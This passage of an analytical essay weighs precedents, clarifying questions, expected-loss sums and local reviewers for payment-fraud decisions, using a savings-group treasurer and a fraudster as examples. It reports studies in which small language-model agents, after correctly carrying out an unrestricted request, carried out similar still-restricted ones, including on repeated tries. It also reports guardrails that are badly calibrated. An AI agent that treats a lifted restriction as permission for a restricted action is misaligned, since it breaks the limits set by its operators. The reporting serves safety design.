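The main difficulty is choosing the right precedent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* repeats the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that any two cases are alike and unlike in countless ways, so someone has to decide which similarities matter. A program that compares payment records would find Victor's account almost identical to the treasurer's. If the library held twelve frauds and three savings groups, because the company mostly investigates frauds, the nearest cases would count against both accounts. If it held mostly savings groups, they would count in favour of both.

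*Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests using principles and cases together. The public would decide cases that illustrate a principle, and a model would learn from their decisions what the principle means. People who start from different principles sometimes reach the same result. One person might want the treasurer's money released because poor people need a way to save, and another because neighbours should be free to make their own arrangements. The case can be useful even if they never settle that difference. But their agreement wouldn't help with Victor unless the record also included what would have changed their minds.

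Even a correct precedent can mislead a model. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave small models queues of requests, such as deleting files or approving refunds. Some queues included a request whose restriction someone had properly lifted, followed a few items later by a similar request that was still restricted. Correctly carrying out the earlier request made all 13 models more likely to carry out the later one. The share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5 to 47.1 percent in the most affected model and by 0.3 percentage points, which could be chance, in the least affected.

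These models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, and in the main tests they didn't reason before acting. The precedent was also the model's own recent decision, not a case from a library. Still, the finding suggests how to write a precedent. When the researchers put each item's status next to it, at least 87 percent of the effect disappeared in every model they tested. The system should therefore record the treasurer's case as "released because all twelve payers confirmed that they were neighbours and expected no profit", and fill in the same two facts for the new account before comparing the cases. Both would be blank for Victor, and the system should ask about any blank, however similar the payments look.

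### Asking for the missing fact

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) shows what can happen when a system doesn't ask for missing context. It tested whether models could judge commands to industrial machines when safety depended on the machine's state, which the command's text didn't give. The test had 50 cases, including 15 pairs that a model could get right only by changing its answer between the two cases. From the text alone, one model allowed everything and a larger one blocked everything. The larger model scored 66 percent and the smaller one 34 percent only because about two-thirds of the cases were unsafe. Neither got any pair right. A simple program given the machine's state got all 50 cases right, but it used the same rules that had defined the correct answers, so this shows only that the extra information was enough to decide.

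Asking takes time and annoys people, so the company has to decide when it is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an account is fraudulent. Suppose the company assigns a loss of 100 to missing a fraud, 20 to blocking an honest account, and 2 to asking a question. The average loss is 100*p* from allowing the account and 20(1 − *p*) from blocking it, so by the threshold formula blocking is better than allowing when *p* is above 20/120, or about 0.17.

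If the answer is completely reliable, asking always costs 2, because the company then makes the right decision. Asking costs less than allowing when *p* is above 0.02, and less than blocking when *p* is below 0.90. The company should therefore ask unless it is almost sure.

People like Victor will lie, of course. If a share *ℓ* of fraudsters lie successfully, asking costs 2 + 100*ℓp*. It is then the cheapest choice only when

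2 / (100(1 − *ℓ*)) < *p* < 18 / (20 + 100*ℓ*).

| Fraudsters who lie successfully | Asking is cheapest when the chance of fraud is |
|---|---|
| None | 2% to 90% |
| 25% | 2.7% to 40% |
| 50% | 4% to 26% |
| 80% | 10% to 18% |
| More than 88% | Never |

The upper limit falls much faster than the lower one rises. An easily faked answer may be enough to clear an account that already looks fairly safe, but not one that looks dangerous.

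This changes the earlier example of 600 savings groups and 400 frauds with identical records. Asking organisers whether the payers knew one another reduced the errors from 400 to 230. But because half of the fraudsters lied, 200 of those errors were missed frauds, each of which now costs five times as much as a false block. Asking therefore costs an average of 22.6 per account, while blocking every account costs 12. The company could contact the payers instead. If that doubled the cost of asking to 4 but only 10 percent of fraudsters got past it, and honest groups failed as often as before, the average would drop to 8.6. A stricter check can be better for the treasurer than a question whose answers the company can't trust, because it gives the company a reason not to block her.

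The company should therefore ask someone with no reason to lie. Victor's payers think they are investing, so if asked what they expect to receive, most will probably mention the profit unless he has coached them. The treasurer's neighbours will say they expect their turn.

These sums also need a realistic estimate of *p*, which classifiers' scores often don't provide. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that every public guardrail they tested was badly calibrated on at least one unfamiliar kind of input, such as a record of an agent's actions. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged more than 30 points. If a guardrail reported a 95 percent chance of fraud when the true chance was 65 percent, the company would block an account it should have asked about. Pham and colleagues reduced the gap by about 35 points in a small guardrail by training it on the same cases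 in several formats and penalising overconfidence more than underconfidence. A payment company would still need to check its scores against what happened to real accounts, and to check savings groups separately if it can identify them.

Banks aren't allowed to disclose alerts, but they could ask every customer who starts to collect regular payments what the payments are for, before any alert occurs. This would mean asking more questions, but the treasurer wouldn't have to explain the payments for the first time on the Friday when a member needs the pot.

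### Review by someone who knows the setting

Some cases remain unclear after a question. Perhaps nine payers confirm the arrangement and three don't reply. A reviewer who has belonged to a savings group might know that members often share a phone, and could ask the nine to put her in touch with the other three. She might also notice that Victor's payers can't say who received the pot last week.

Such reviewers are scarce. Reviewing 500 doubtful accounts a day at 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours, or 24 people working seven hours each. If asking questions first settled 80 percent of the cases, five people could handle the rest. But five people can't cover the customs and languages of a whole country, and a reviewer who understands market groups in one city may know nothing about migrants' groups in another. The company could pay members of traders' associations to review a few cases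 each week, as long as it showed them only the facts they needed and never gave them the account of a relative or rival.

Delays can grow quickly even when there seem to be enough reviewers. In a simple model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and take varying times, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(*μ* − *λ*), where *μ* is the number of cases a reviewer can finish per hour and *λ* is the number that arrive. If she can finish three cases an hour and 2.4 arrive, a decision takes an hour and 40 minutes on average. If 2.8 arrive, it takes five hours. Savings groups that all pay out on Friday evening would make the delays worse. The company could keep spare reviewers for Fridays, or hold only the disputed pot and leave the rest of the account open, as Thai banks pledged to do with suspect payments.

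Local reviewers will also disagree, and some will favour people like themselves. To measure consistency, the company can occasionally give two of them the same case without telling either. When most accounts are honest, raw agreement overstates their consistency. Two reviewers who each released 90 percent of accounts at random would agree 82 percent of the time, so reviewers who agreed 91 percent of the time would be halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The two people who first labelled each Bluesky post in Majumdar and colleagues' study got about 81 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. When reviewers disagree, they should write down the fact that divided them, because the company may not yet be asking about it.

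An appeal lets the treasurer supply information missing from the record, so the notice has to tell her what would help. If it reads "We could not confirm that your payers know you" rather than "Your account broke our policy", she knows to ask three neighbours to answer their phones. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal and be able to depart from the policy's wording if its purpose gives no reason to hold the money.

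Successful appeals are useful evidence but a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose the company blocks 1,000 accounts, 300 of them wrongly, and 30 of those 300 customers appeal and win. The company may conclude that 3 percent of its blocks were wrong, when the true figure is 30 percent. A careful review of 100 randomly chosen blocks would find about 30 mistakes. The company should also check a random sample of accounts it allowed, because people whose accounts were wrongly allowed have no reason to appeal.

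The company should then use a reversal to improve how it handles similar cases, as well as to fix one customer's account. If the reviewer released the treasurer's money because her neighbours confirmed the arrangement, the company can correct the label in its training data, add the case to its precedents and routinely ask for that kind of confirmation. If it only raised the threshold until her account passed, Victor's account would pass too.

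*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a tool that could help direct reviewers' time. It uses a classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to conflict with the developer's policy. On two sets of English conversations, it brought three classifiers closer to the policy without retraining. Agreement with human labels improved in four of the six combinations of classifier and dataset. Developers can also use the estimates to detect changes in the incoming cases. The tool needs access to the classifier's internals, and it compares verdicts with the policy as given, so if the policy itself bans what the treasurer does, the tool will not identify flagging her as an error.

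Exceptions and precedents should also have expiry dates, because fraudsters learn what gets an account approved and groups change how they pay. The company might review each precedent after six months, or sooner if a fraudster gets through by imitating it. If each review took half an hour, 200 precedents would need 200 hours a year, which is manageable for a large company but a burden for a small one. The reviewer should look at recent cases and ask members whether the norm still holds, since a long run of harmless approvals can hide a growing risk, as it did with the space shuttle. If nobody renews a precedent in time, the system should go back to asking questions rather than blocking, so that honest groups aren't blocked because the company missed a deadline.

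### Where fixed rules are better

A fixed rule is usually better when the record contains every fact the decision depends on. If Grace, the onion seller, has told her agent not to spend more than 200 dollars a day, a program can add up the day's payments and block any that would exceed the limit. A language model that considered precedents would be slower and might make an exception.

Fixed rules also withstand repeated attempts. A program that checks whether a manager has approved a refund gives the same answer every time. By contrast, in Tian and colleagues' experiments, the most affected model received the same forbidden request in ten separate sessions after correctly releasing one item. It complied at least once in about three-quarters of the cases.

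Severe harm is another reason for a firm rule. Suppose a missed case counts as a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, the other losses stay the same, and half of the people with bad intentions lie successfully. Blocking then has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.4 percent. For something like dangerous work on viruses, a developer should not accept a plausible explanation without independent proof, such as confirmation from a known laboratory.

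Some fixed rules would help the treasurer. The company could promise never to hold more than the disputed amount, and to release any pot under 300 dollars after one working day unless a reviewer has found specific evidence of fraud. She could plan around that promise, and a busy or prejudiced reviewer couldn't keep her money by leaving the case open. Victor could also exploit the promise by opening ten accounts to collect ten small pots, so the company would have to limit it to one account per verified person and accept that he will sometimes get away with 240 dollars.
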